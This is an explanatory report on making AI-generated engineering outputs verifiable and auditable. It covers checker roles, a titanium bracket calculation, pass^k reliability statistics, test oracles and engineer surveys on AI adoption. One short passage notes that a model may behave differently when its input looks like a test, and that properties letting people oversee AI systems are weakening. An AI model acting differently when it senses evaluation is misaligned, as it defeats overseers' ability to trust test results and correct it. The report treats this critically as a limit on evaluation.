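# Auditable and Verifiable AI Outputs in Safety-Critical Engineering

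## What do auditability and verifiability mean in engineering?

Engineers look for verifiability and auditability in the calculations, code and documents behind an aircraft, a reactor or a bridge. An output is verifiable if someone who does not trust its producer can check it with acceptable effort. It is auditable if a third party can later reconstruct, from records, how people and tools made, checked and approved it. Both ideas are decades older than modern AI, but they matter for AI because engineers now use it to produce some of this work. An AI output here means anything an AI system produces for engineering use, such as a number, a script, a drawing, a requirement or a section of a report.

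The strictest demands come from safety-critical engineering, where a failure can harm users, the public or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, notes that the fatality risk on commercial jets, for example, was 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person flying every day would go roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident. No test programme can demonstrate a rate that low before an aircraft enters service, so much of the confidence in its safety has to come from analysis, and from how engineers check that analysis and keep a record of it.

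### How a calculation gets accepted

Usually, one engineer does the calculation, a second checks it and a third person approves it. WSRC's *Engineering Calculations* (2007), a procedure from the contractor that ran the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, describes what each does.

The first engineer, the originator, numbers every input and assumption and gives each a source or a justification. The originator then describes the method step by step, with units and the name of any computer code, and finally states whether the result meets the objective. In the procedure's example, a structure can withstand a 117 mph wind, but the design basis requires 178 mph.

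The checker must not have taken part in the detailed development of the calculation. Checkers review the logic, assumptions, references and computations, and confirm that any earlier calculation this one relies on is no longer preliminary. Their signature attests that the result is technically correct and valid for its intended use. The manager's signature attests only that the other two were qualified and followed the right procedure; the manager does not repeat the calculation.

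The complete calculation then goes to document control with its number, revision status and the name and version of the software. The file must hold enough input information for someone to repeat all the analyses. Staff correct a revised sheet by striking a single line through the old text, then initialing and dating the change. They may not use correction fluid, and a voided sheet stays in the file with VOID written across it.

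US law imposes the same separation of roles on commercial reactors. Under *Appendix B to Part 50* of the federal energy regulations, dating from 1970, a design must be checked by someone other than its designer, though both may work for the same organisation. Records must be identifiable and retrievable, and auditors may not have direct responsibility for the area they audit. In aviation, EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, a European rule, requires design organisations to maintain an independent verification function for their demonstration of compliance. The British regulator's guidance, the CAA's *AMC 21.A.239(b) Design assurance system*, assigns this verification to a person who did not create the compliance data and who signs to show the check. Similarly, Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* requires engineers to certify professional skill and care in both the design and the check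 of a highway structure.

The depth of the check depends on the stakes. *Technical Reviews*, a companion procedure at Savannah River, distinguishes a design check by an uninvolved peer from a more rigorous design verification, which can include testing or a separate calculation by another method. *Design Control*, a handbook by Lara, Tifft and colleagues for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says the depth should depend on importance to safety, complexity, degree of standardisation, the state of the art and similarity to proven designs. It adds that a cursory look by a supervisor does not count. Inspectors, who may open the file years later, should often do a simplified calculation of their own.

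The paperwork exists so that a later reader can check the work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Design Analysis and Calculations* (1999) says a technically qualified person must be able to verify the results "without recourse to the originator". The originator may have retired, died or forgotten the details. If the originator was an AI system, its supplier may have withdrawn that version.

### One bracket calculation

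Suppose a titanium bracket supports a pipe on the hot side of a jet engine. It projects 150 mm from its mounting, has a rectangular section 40 mm wide and 20 mm deep, and carries 8,000 N at its tip. Simple beam theory gives the peak bending stress:

σ = 6FL / (bh²) = (6 × 8,000 × 150) / (40 × 20²) = 450 MPa

The metal's yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, must be at least 1.5 times this stress. For the common alloy Ti-6Al-4V, yield strength is about 880 MPa at room temperature and 620 MPa at 400 °C. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study of an AI agent at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components in Sweden, uses these figures to show how a language model can apply the room-temperature strength to a part at 400 °C. The bracket then passes with a factor of 1.96, when the correct strength gives a factor of 1.38 and it should fail.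 This is a silent error, a mistake that triggers no warning and leaves a plausible result.

*Accuracy* is the share of a system's outputs that are correct over a defined set of tasks. If an AI system gets 98 of 100 bracket calculations right, its accuracy is 98%, but an engineer cannot tell from that figure whether a particular calculation is one of the two wrong ones.

*Verification* settles that for the single case. It means showing that a particular output meets its stated requirements, here by looking up the strength at 400 °C and redoing the division. *Validation* means showing that the requirements and the result suit the real purpose. The National Academies put the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system. Thicken the bracket to 25 mm and the stress drops to 288 MPa, comfortably inside the limit. If the pipe also vibrates, and nobody wrote vibration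 into the requirement, the bracket can pass verification and still crack in service. The reverse happens too, when everyone has agreed on the right loads and nobody has checked the arithmetic. (Usage varies between fields. Lara and colleagues define verification more narrowly, as checking that design documents correctly carry over the information in their sources.)

*Verifiability* depends on what the producer supplies with an answer. If an AI reports only that "the bracket passes", it may be right, but a reviewer would have to redo the analysis to confirm it, so the AI has saved no work. A reviewer who also has the formula, its five inputs and a source for each can check the answer in a few minutes, though an answer can be verifiable without anyone having checked it.

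A check also does not guarantee *auditability*. If two engineers work out the bracket calculation on a whiteboard, agree, and wipe the board, the result is verified, but in ten years nobody will be able to show how. A wrong calculation can still be fully auditable. A file might record that an engineer used 880 MPa, where the number came from, and who checked and approved it. An investigator can then find the error, see why the check missed it, and search for other parts with the same fault.

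*Provenance* is the recorded origin of an output: its sources, model, prompt, tools, versions and people. *Traceability* means working links between the output, its sources and the requirements it serves. A folder can record provenance by holding the database version, the load file and the name of the model that wrote the script, but traceability is poor if nothing links these records to lines of the calculation. If the engine maker then raises the load, it is hard to find every result that used the old one. A requirements database can have good traceability but incomplete provenance, for example if it links requirement 47 to the bracket report but does not record that a language model drafted the report.

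*Repeatability* means that the same system gives the same result when it runs again on the same input. *Reproducibility* means that another party can recreate the result from its record. A script on one engineer's laptop may return 450 MPa every time but fail on every other machine because it depends on a file that nobody archived. An AI system may write a differently worded script at each attempt, but if the engineer files the script that produced the accepted number, along with its inputs and software versions, another party can reproduce that number without running the AI. A repeatable and reproducible result can still be wrong. If 880 MPa is an incorrect input, a script that contains it will return the same incorrect result, 1.96, on every run.

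### Explainability is something else

*Explainability* is the ability to account for why a model answered as it did. An engineer can have it without auditability, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. If an engineer asks a language model why it chose 880 MPa, it will generate a fluent explanation that may have little to do with the computation behind the number. Even if researchers traced the number through the model's internal workings to its cause, an auditor would still need to know which version ran, which load file it used, which requirement the answer was meant to meet, and who checked it.

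A file can also be complete without explaining the model's internals. Engineers have always treated human colleagues this way. WSRC asks for the originator's method, inputs and sources, but not for an account of the originator's thinking. Explicit logic doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can follow the trail, either. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues report that engineers describe even rule-based design software as a black box, because the chains of rules grow too long for a practitioner to trace. Explainability probably helps most after a failure, when someone has to guess which other outputs share the same fault.

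### How language models, retrieval and agents work

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model takes in everything in its context window, which holds its instructions, the user's question and all the text generated so far. From this it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

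A sampling rule picks one token, the software appends it to the context window, and the loop repeats until the model generates a stop marker. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can yield different answers. Many models now also generate scratch text first, in which they can reconsider an initial attempt. This makes a correct answer more likely, but the scratch text comes from the same loop, which doesn't look anything up. The model outputs 880 MPa because it is a likely continuation, presumably since the room-temperature value appears most often with the alloy's name.

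In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, such as a company's design manuals, and places the matching passages in the context window before the model answers. An off-the-shelf model has no knowledge of a firm's internal tools and procedures, and retrieval is often the only way to supply it. Retrieval also gives the engineer a source to check the answer against. But the search can return a superseded revision, and even when it finds the correct table, the model can take a value from the wrong row.

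Pradas-Gómez and colleagues adopt the definition that an AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model generates a structured request with a function name and arguments, such as a query to a materials database for Ti-6Al-4V at 400 °C. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the request and appends the result to the context window, and the model then generates its next step. The loop ends when the task is done, or when the model hits an obstacle and hands control back to the engineer.

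The GKN system deliberately uses this split. The language model interprets written procedures, inspects the input files and writes processing scripts, while engineering calculations run in verified deterministic tools, which return the same output for the same input, such as an established stress solver. For the bracket, the strength would come from a database and the stress from a solver, and both calls would be logged. This prevents calculation errors by the model, but not errors in the inputs its scripts give the solver. If a script labels a load in pounds-force as newtons, the solver will still run and will understate the stress more than fourfold. The system's designers expect its acceptance for certification work to be contested.

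### AI that helps design a product and AI inside it

In all of these examples the AI is an engineering tool whose output people can check before anyone builds or flies the part. AI can also be a component of the product, such as the vision system that recognises pedestrians for a car. The National Academies deal with this second case, which has largely separate difficulties, such as rain and fog, objects that never appeared in the training data, and conditions that drift after deployment. A perception system makes its mistakes while the car is moving, so no engineer can check its output before the car acts on it.

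The two cases require different evidence. For a component, engineers must show that the trained model behaves acceptably across its whole operating domain. For a tool, they can check each output, or they can try to justify checking less through tool qualification, a formal process for establishing confidence in the tool. The two cases are easiest to confuse when a model writes code. A language model that drafts the software for a brake controller is a tool, because only the code ends up in the car. That code is fixed text, which engineers can review, analyse and test like any other code.

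As of late 2026, engineers use AI for four main kinds of work. The first is analysis scripts, which convert data, prepare inputs for a solver and process its output. Simulation vendors such as ANSYS and COMSOL also build assistants into their products. The second is embedded code, the software that runs on controllers inside a machine. The third is requirements, where AI drafts them, looks for conflicts and breaks them down into functions. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues cite a demonstration by Massoudi and Fuge in which agents did this at the concept stage and also weighed alternative architectures. The fourth is safety documents: hazard analyses, licensing reports and assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or result is acceptable for a stated use.

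Mistakes are much easier to find in some of these outputs than in others. An engineer can rerun a script on a known case, or compile and test code. But a hazard missing from a safety document produces no error message, so finding it takes a reader who knows the plant well enough to notice the omission.

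## Why is high accuracy not enough?

An accuracy score describes a large set of outputs, but an engineer has to accept or reject one. Suppose an AI system converts 2,000 load values from an engine maker's file into the units and format that a stress solver needs, and its accuracy on such values is 99.9%. The expected number of errors is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is

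1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86

So the file probably contains an error, and the score doesn't show which values are wrong. Spot checks don't help much. If two values are wrong, an engineer who checks 100 of the 2,000 values at random has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance that the whole file is clean, the system would need an accuracy of about 99.9974%, or one error in 39,000 values.

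In practice, errors often cluster. A system with the same 99.9% accuracy could convert 999 files in 1,000 perfectly and apply the wrong factor to every value in the remaining one. The chance that a given file contains an error would then be 0.1% instead of 86%. An engineer would want to check this system quite differently from one whose errors are scattered across files, even though both have the same accuracy.

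*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) makes the same complaint about how developers evaluate AI agents. Accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file. The paper proposes twelve further measures. One of them, outcome consistency, runs each task several times, takes the success rate p on each task, and averages (2p − 1)² across tasks. Of two agents that are both 90% accurate, one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth gets 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task gets 0.64. Another measure, discrimination, pairs every success with every failure and counts how often the agent was more confident in the success. Discrimination would matter most for the load file, because an agent that scored well on it would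 direct the engineer to the suspect values. Across 15 models released over about two years, the paper found that reliability improved only slightly as accuracy rose. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have changed.

Verifiability deals with the errors that remain. Imagine a system that is only 90% accurate but attaches to each load value its line in the source file and the conversion factor, so that a short independent program can recompute it. If that check catches 99.5% of errors, the number of wrong values that survive is

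2,000 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 1

In a file of 2,000 values, a 99.9% accurate system leaves two errors if it returns bare numbers that nobody can easily check. A 90% accurate system makes 200 errors, but if its output can be checked and the check catches 99.5% of the errors, someone corrects 199 and one remains. Higher accuracy still helps because it reduces both the rework and the number of errors the check has to catch. A 99.5% catch rate is only plausible for something like arithmetic, not for spotting a hazard that a safety document leaves out.

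### What a run of passes proves

Suppose the developers test the system before anyone uses it, and it passes every time. If its true probability of success is p, the chance of k passes in k independent trials is p^k. When p is low, a long run of passes would be a fluke, so a tester can rule out any value of p that gives the run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies p^k = 0.05, which gives

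p = 0.05^(1/k)

If a system passes ten trials in a row, the lower bound on its reliability at 95% confidence is only 74%. A system that fails a quarter of the time has a better than 5% chance of passing all ten.

| Passes in a row, no failures | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of consecutive passes needed to demonstrate a given accuracy is three divided by the failure rate. Demonstrating the 99.9974% accuracy needed for the load file would take about 117,000 correct values in a row. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to demonstrate 99% accuracy from 299 to 473.

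Pradas-Gómez and colleagues evaluate agents with a measure called pass^k, under which an agent passes a task only if it gets it right in all k independent attempts. This is much stricter than average accuracy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing at k = 10. They recommend k = 3 during development and at least 10 for deployment, with more as the agent's autonomy or the stakes increase. (Their own agent passed ten runs out of ten at GKN, so by this bound it has shown 74% on that task.)

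Pradas-Gómez and colleagues compare pass^k with the way aerospace engineers qualify materials. The strength of an alloy varies from sample to sample, so engineers design to a value that a stated share of the material will exceed, at a stated confidence. The US rule for large aircraft, *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*, requires 99% probability with 95% confidence where a single member carries the load and its failure would destroy the component's structural integrity. Engineers call this A-basis. B-basis lowers the probability to 90%, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues put a third level, S-basis, at 50%. An agent would need 299 straight passes to match A-basis, 29 to match B-basis and 5 to match S-basis. Their recommended minimum of ten falls between S-basis and B-basis, far below the A-basis level that the rule requires for critical single members.

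Even 299 passes would give less protection than an A-basis strength. A bar slightly below the design strength is only slightly weak, and the designer also applies a safety factor. Software has no equivalent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that a small change in a program's input can cause a sudden jump in its output, and that there is usually no identifiable stress for a designer to build in a margin against. If an AI mistakes pounds-force for newtons, the error is far too big for a safety factor of 1.5 to cover.

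There is also the matter of what gets sampled. A materials laboratory tests many batches, whereas ten runs of one load file are more like ten samples cut from the same bar. Reliability in use is a weighted sum over all the kinds of case that come up:

p(use) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Overall reliability is the average of the success rates on each kind of case, weighted by each kind's share of the work. Passing one kind of case 299 times shows that the success rate on that kind is at least 99%, but leaves the other rates unknown. If that kind makes up 2% of the work, the test shows only that overall reliability is at least about 2%. Passing 299 cases drawn at random from real work, each tried once, would support an overall figure of 99%.

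Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call for many test cases and report that evaluation sets in practice grow to hundreds. Repeating the same cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 300 cases each pass ten times, the 3,000 passes seem to support an accuracy of 99.9%. But if a case that passes once tends to pass every time, the tester has only about 300 independent results, which support an accuracy closer to 99% on new cases.

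The evidence also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require a fresh evaluation after any change to the model, prompt, tools or documentation. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that a bad fix to ordinary software can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to regain confidence from testing is another long run without failures.

### Failures too rare to test for

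For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even a system at that limit would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05, as before, gives T ≈ 3/λ, so a rate of one in a billion hours needs about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through a case ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would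 take an average of 114 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini took a Bayesian approach, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior view, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To give a billion more hours the same chance, the observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure or have had very strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

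Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the returns diminish. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing improved the mean time to failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Engineers who adjust an AI's prompt after every failed case will probably see diminishing returns too.

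These figures are for software that runs continuously, such as flight controls that process ten or more inputs a second. An AI design tool handles separate jobs, perhaps a few a day, which makes the problem much easier. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Suppose a firm will tolerate one wrong load file in 10,000. It needs to produce about 30,000 test files without an error, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per file with 100 copies of the agent running in parallel. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every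 case.

Knowing whether the 30,000 answers are right is the harder part. Butler and Finelli warn that judging an answer can take much longer than producing it. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that such tests shift the doubt to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, meaning whatever supplies the correct answers.

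### Why a test score may not carry over to real work

Oracles are sometimes wrong, even when experts write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with reference answers from specialists. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 at an average cost of under $3 each. It had at first appeared to miss several more, but when the team took these back to the specialists, the agent turned out to be right and the reference solutions wrong.

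Those mistakes were found because the agent and the specialist disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, the evaluation would have recorded a pass. Errors in the answer key therefore limit what a test can prove, and demonstrating 99.9% reliability requires a key that is wrong much less often than once in 1,000 answers. Sample size is also a limit, because even if the 50 problems were a random sample of such work, 49 correct answers would show with 95% confidence only that reliability is at least about 91%.

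Tests also have to resemble the work. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must match operational use statistically, and that nobody knew how to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. This matters even more for systems that learn from data because, as the National Academies note, statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases and better on common ones. If an AI is 99.9% accurate on routine load cases and 80% accurate on unusual ones, it scores 98.9% on a test where 5% of cases are unusual. On a new engine programme where 40% are unusual, the same AI is 92% accurate.

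Correlated errors are another problem because they make a combined result less reliable than the individual error rates suggest. If three systems are each wrong once in 1,000 cases and fail independently, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in a million. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Copies of a single language model share the same training and weights, so their mistakes are presumably even more alike than those of programs written separately by people.

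Correlated errors also affect grading. Hundreds of cases repeated k times are too many for people to mark, so Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend automated checks, which may include a language model as judge. If the judge is prone to the same error as the agent, it will mark the agent's wrong answer as correct. Correlated errors can also make a score too low. In Chandra and colleagues' evaluation, an agent built on the open model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. This was largely why it solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without it (26).

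A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test than when it looks like real work. This is probably a bigger problem for tests of a model's conduct than for tests of its unit conversions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

### Could evaluation results be enough on their own?

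Pradas-Gómez and colleagues think engineers should judge AI agents by their performance in task evaluations, not by expectations inherited from deterministic software. They see an agent's occasional errors and its flexibility as inseparable. A conventional script does exactly what its author wrote, so if a supplier switches from metric to imperial units, it can produce wrong loads every time without warning, whereas an agent may detect the change. They add that John von Neumann showed in 1956 how to build reliable systems from unreliable components, and that statistical methods in AI have repeatedly replaced hand-written rules once those methods performed well at scale.

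The argument can be taken further, since nobody asks a human engineer for 299 consecutive correct calculations. Aviation has also long accepted software without a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 paper gave a deliberately unflattering summary of DO-178B, then the civil aviation software standard. By their account, the standard requires a very low failure probability, but because nobody can prove that in practice, certification uses some other, insufficient method. In the physics evaluation, the specialists' solutions contained several errors, while the best agent failed to solve one problem. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it assists, holding it to a higher standard could make products less safe.

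Like an AI's record, an individual engineer's record of correct calculations falls far short of proving the reliability that safety requires. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. Starting from no prior view, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an engineer with 100 correct calculations and no errors, that is about 99%. But firms don't accept the engineer's calculations on the strength of that record. At Savannah River, even the most experienced originator's work goes to an independent checker. Comparing AI with engineers therefore supports letting an AI draft a calculation, but not skipping the check.

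Determining whether engineers or AI are safer would also require error rates for both on the same tasks, under the same checks. The physics result suggests that AI could make fewer errors on well-defined calculations. Even then, a flaw in one model can recur in every project that uses it, while a firm's engineers differ from one another and are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues are right that determinism is a poor test of correctness. They can settle for ten evaluation runs because their approach also keeps the engineer accountable for reviewing the outputs and leaves the firm's existing quality processes in place. Much of the work of catching errors therefore falls to the review. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. If a firm wants no more than one undetected error per 1,000 outputs, its review would then have to catch 99.6% of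 the errors, which is a lot to ask of human reviewers. After 299 passes on varied, representative cases, a catch rate of 90% would be enough. Von Neumann's redundancy doesn't remove the need for review either, since it works well only if the components fail more or less independently.

Accepting an AI's output on evaluation results alone is easiest to justify for a narrow task with tens of thousands of representative test cases and a reliable source of correct answers. Converting load files may well qualify. But if a program can work out the correct answers for 30,000 test files, an engineer can usually run it on the real file too and check the AI's output directly, instead of inferring from a score that it is probably right. The exception is a test built backwards from a known answer, for example by scrambling the labels in a clean set of loads and asking the AI to restore them. Nobody has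 the clean original of a real file, so the engineer has to rely much more on the evaluation.

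## Do engineers hold back from AI for these reasons?

Engineers mostly do not hold back from using AI for everyday work. In the 2026 surveys, a clear majority of respondents already use it, often without any formal record of how they used it. They are much more reluctant to rely on it for decisions that affect safety, partly because its output is hard to check and record. Security rules, scattered data and old software also contribute to that reluctance.

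The claim that verifiability and auditability are preconditions for adoption can mean either that engineers won't use an AI system if they can't check or trace its output, or that they shouldn't. People in the industry tend to shift from one meaning to the other. Nearly all the evidence comes from interviews and polls, and what engineers and managers say there may differ from what they do under a deadline.

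### What companies told interviewers

The fullest account of companies' reasons comes from Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, a study funded by the MIT Initiative for New Manufacturing. They held 33 interviews, most lasting 30 to 60 minutes, at 28 companies: six large enterprises, including NASA and GE Vernova, 14 small or medium firms, five AI developers and three vendors of design and manufacturing software. The team chose organisations already active in these fields, sometimes through referrals from interviewees, and deliberately included sceptics and firms that had not adopted AI. The researchers drew their themes from the transcripts instead of starting with a fixed list, and gave more weight to ideas that came up in more than one of the four groups.

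A study like this can show what reasons people give but, as the team acknowledges, not how common each reason is. Eight of the 28 companies also sell AI or engineering software, and none of the company descriptions matches a carmaker or a structural design practice.

The main finding is that model capability limits adoption less than data, security, regulation and old software do. One engineer at a large enterprise interviewed 22 in-house experts and found 26 different data sources. Another said finding a historical design could take weeks or months. Nearly every organisation named data privacy as its main concern or a critical constraint. Defence contractors work under ITAR, the US export rules for military technology, and keep some data on networks with no outside connection. They can't send that data to a cloud model, however good its audit trail. Many engineering programs also predate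 AI agents by decades and can be operated only by clicking through menus.

Several interviewees did ask for auditability, because they have to defend their work to regulators, insurers and courts. They wanted the system to log AI outputs and make tool actions replayable, so that someone could rerun a call to a solver and see what happened. They also wanted a record of who or what carried out each step, and a *diff* for every AI-generated change, showing exactly what differs between the old version and the new one. If an agent thickened a bracket from 20 mm to 25 mm, the diff would show that edit and whether the agent had also altered the load.

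It is unclear how these demands rank against the other barriers. Edwards and colleagues call data the major constraint but say elsewhere that security and compliance dominate in many cases. For safety-critical work, they call the lack of engineering-grade verification perhaps the single greatest barrier. The most natural reading is that these barriers matter at different stages. A firm needs usable data and permission to share it before it can try an AI system, and verification then determines how much work the firm hands over.

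The barriers also overlap. Many older programs keep no structured log, so an agent that operates one can't easily leave a replayable record. Firms that complain about old software may therefore have the same problem as firms that complain about auditability.

Perhaps the clearest case of verifiability changing a decision comes from Cyvl, a company that inspects roads with sensors and AI. A customer hesitated to adopt its tool but quickly came around when Cyvl showed that they could download the exact data behind the results and validate it in their own software. This is a single anecdote told by the seller.

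For other organisations, the precondition for using AI is a working review process, which they had already built to catch human mistakes. A manager at a major defence contractor said the firm uses the same checkpoints for AI decisions as for human ones. A NASA engineer saw no reason to abandon the agency's design reviews, but thought it might need more frequent ones as AI speeds up the work.

Embedded software developers who took part in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) said that certification frameworks give little guidance on outputs that vary between runs or model versions. They also could not "check in" a language model alongside their code, which would let a later engineer trace how the code came about. This uncertainty slows adoption, especially in safety-critical work. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds a similar mix of barriers,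 including confidentiality and legacy systems, but less evidence on how they interact. Without that evidence, it is hard to say how much adoption would rise if only auditability improved.

### What engineers say in surveys

Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) reports that 89% of engineers who use AI trust its results only after verification. The company has an interest in this finding because it publishes online calculators, which the report recommends at the end as a complement to AI. According to Buntz (2026), in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*, the survey ran from 20 January to 12 February 2026 and reached 403 engineers and engineering students in the US, of whom 347 used AI. Among these users, 5.8% trusted results without hesitation and 5.5% didn't trust them at all but still used AI.

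When asked how they verify a result, 52% of users said they do a quick calculation by hand, 29% said they consult a manual or textbook, and 14% said they accept the result if the reasoning looks correct. This last group is larger than the 5.8% who trust AI without hesitation, so some of the cautious majority presumably count reading the AI's explanation as verification.

The most popular check, reworking the arithmetic by hand, would miss an error like the bracket's wrong yield strength, but consulting a manual could catch it. Neither check leaves a record unless the engineer files it, so the 89% figure supports a demand for verifiability but provides little evidence about auditability.

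The survey also can't show whether poor verifiability keeps engineers away from AI. The results on trust cover only people who already use it. The 56 respondents who don't use AI would be the most informative group, but the published results don't include their reasons.

As AI use becomes routine, what people say about checking may also differ more from what they do. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) compared students' answers before and after a semester. The share who used AI for mechanics at least weekly rose from 37% to 51%. Answers describing re-solving the problem as a check rose only from 25 to 30, while those describing minimal or occasional checking rose from 5 to 12. The students reported on their own behaviour, and practising engineers face heavier consequences for a mistake.

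Professional bodies have asked broader questions. A 2024 poll by IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, published in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, found that 54% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions in engineering projects and 66% worried about reduced human oversight. NCSEA, which represents US structural engineers' associations, found that 85% of respondents saw transparency as a key area to address, though 67% were interested in adopting AI if they had the right tools and training. NCSEA did not publish its survey's date or sample size. The survey probably dates from the same period as *Towards AI Adoption in the Structural Engineering Profession* (Sundal, Martin and colleagues, 2025), which described most firms as still learning what was available.

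*AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) presents a survey on construction by RICS, the professional body for surveyors. ASCE, the American civil engineers' society, reported on a poll of infrastructure leaders that the software vendor Bentley Systems ran with a law firm and two consultancies. Bentley also sponsored ASCE's article. UpCodes' *The State of AI in AEC* (2026), another vendor survey, covers architecture, engineering and construction, and some of its respondents were recruited from the company's own users.

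| Survey | Respondents | Who ran it | Reported AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Calculator | 403 US engineers and students, early 2026 | Calculator publisher | 86% |
| IMechE | 125 readers, 2024 | Professional body | 42% of organisations |
| NCSEA | Structural engineers, number and date not given | Professional body | Almost 30% weekly or daily |
| Storey and colleagues | 1,883 construction professionals, early 2026 | Professional body | About two-thirds |
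| ASCE | 130 infrastructure leaders, 2025 | Software vendor and partners | Nearly all trying or using it |
| UpCodes | 889 building professionals, published 2026 | Software vendor | 81% monthly |

These percentages aren't comparable, because "use" can mean anything from one pilot project to daily work. In construction, for example, Storey and colleagues show that 39% of respondents reported early pilots and 19% regular use in specific processes, but only about 4% widespread use.

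The engineering surveys also all rely on self-reports, and none examined actual calculations or drawings for AI use. In software, at least one study has measured AI use directly. Buntz cites a Complexity Science Hub study which found that the AI-assisted share of new US Python code on GitHub rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% by late 2024.

The most favourable view of AI comes from a company that sells design-review software. In CoLab Software's *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Engineering*, a survey of 250 engineering leaders, 74% said AI already outperforms human checkers on basic design checks. CoLab did not report a test of AI against human checkers on the same drawings, so this figure reflects opinion. The leaders may still be right about simple checks, such as those for a missing tolerance or an outdated title block. Only 56% of them said that reviewers apply company standards consistently,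 so an AI could do better by applying the same rule every time. All 250 said it was important to adopt AI fully within one to two years, which suggests that the sample was unusually enthusiastic or the question was leading.

### Using AI without a record

Firms often start using AI before they set up records and controls, which suggests that auditability is often not a precondition in practice. In the Omni Calculator survey, about 20% of respondents called their workplace or school policy a grey area and another 5.5% didn't know the rules. About 26% of NCSEA's respondents said their organisation had a formal AI policy. ASCE reported that more than a third of firms had limited or no project controls for managing risk when they used AI in design and construction.

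In the survey, 43% of construction respondents said their organisations weren't aligned with the RICS professional standard for responsible AI use, including 26% who didn't know it existed. This is partly because the standard took effect in March 2026, the last month of the survey quarter. Storey and colleagues advise firms to start documenting AI's part in their work immediately, but they list oversight with audit trails among the actions for 2028–29, years after most firms began using AI.

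Some people use AI against the rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Engineers are Optimistic, but AI Skills Gaps Continue* covers a survey of nearly 5,400 science and technology professionals by the recruitment company Specialist Staffing Group. More than half said they use unauthorised AI at work every week, and 22% of engineers named controlling staff use of AI as a challenge for their organisation. IT Brief UK's *Half of UK tech staff turning to risky 'shadow AI'* (2025) covers the British part of the survey, in which 81% of technology workers recognised the risks, but 39% relied on unapproved tools to work faster and 17% said they would struggle to meet deadlines without them.

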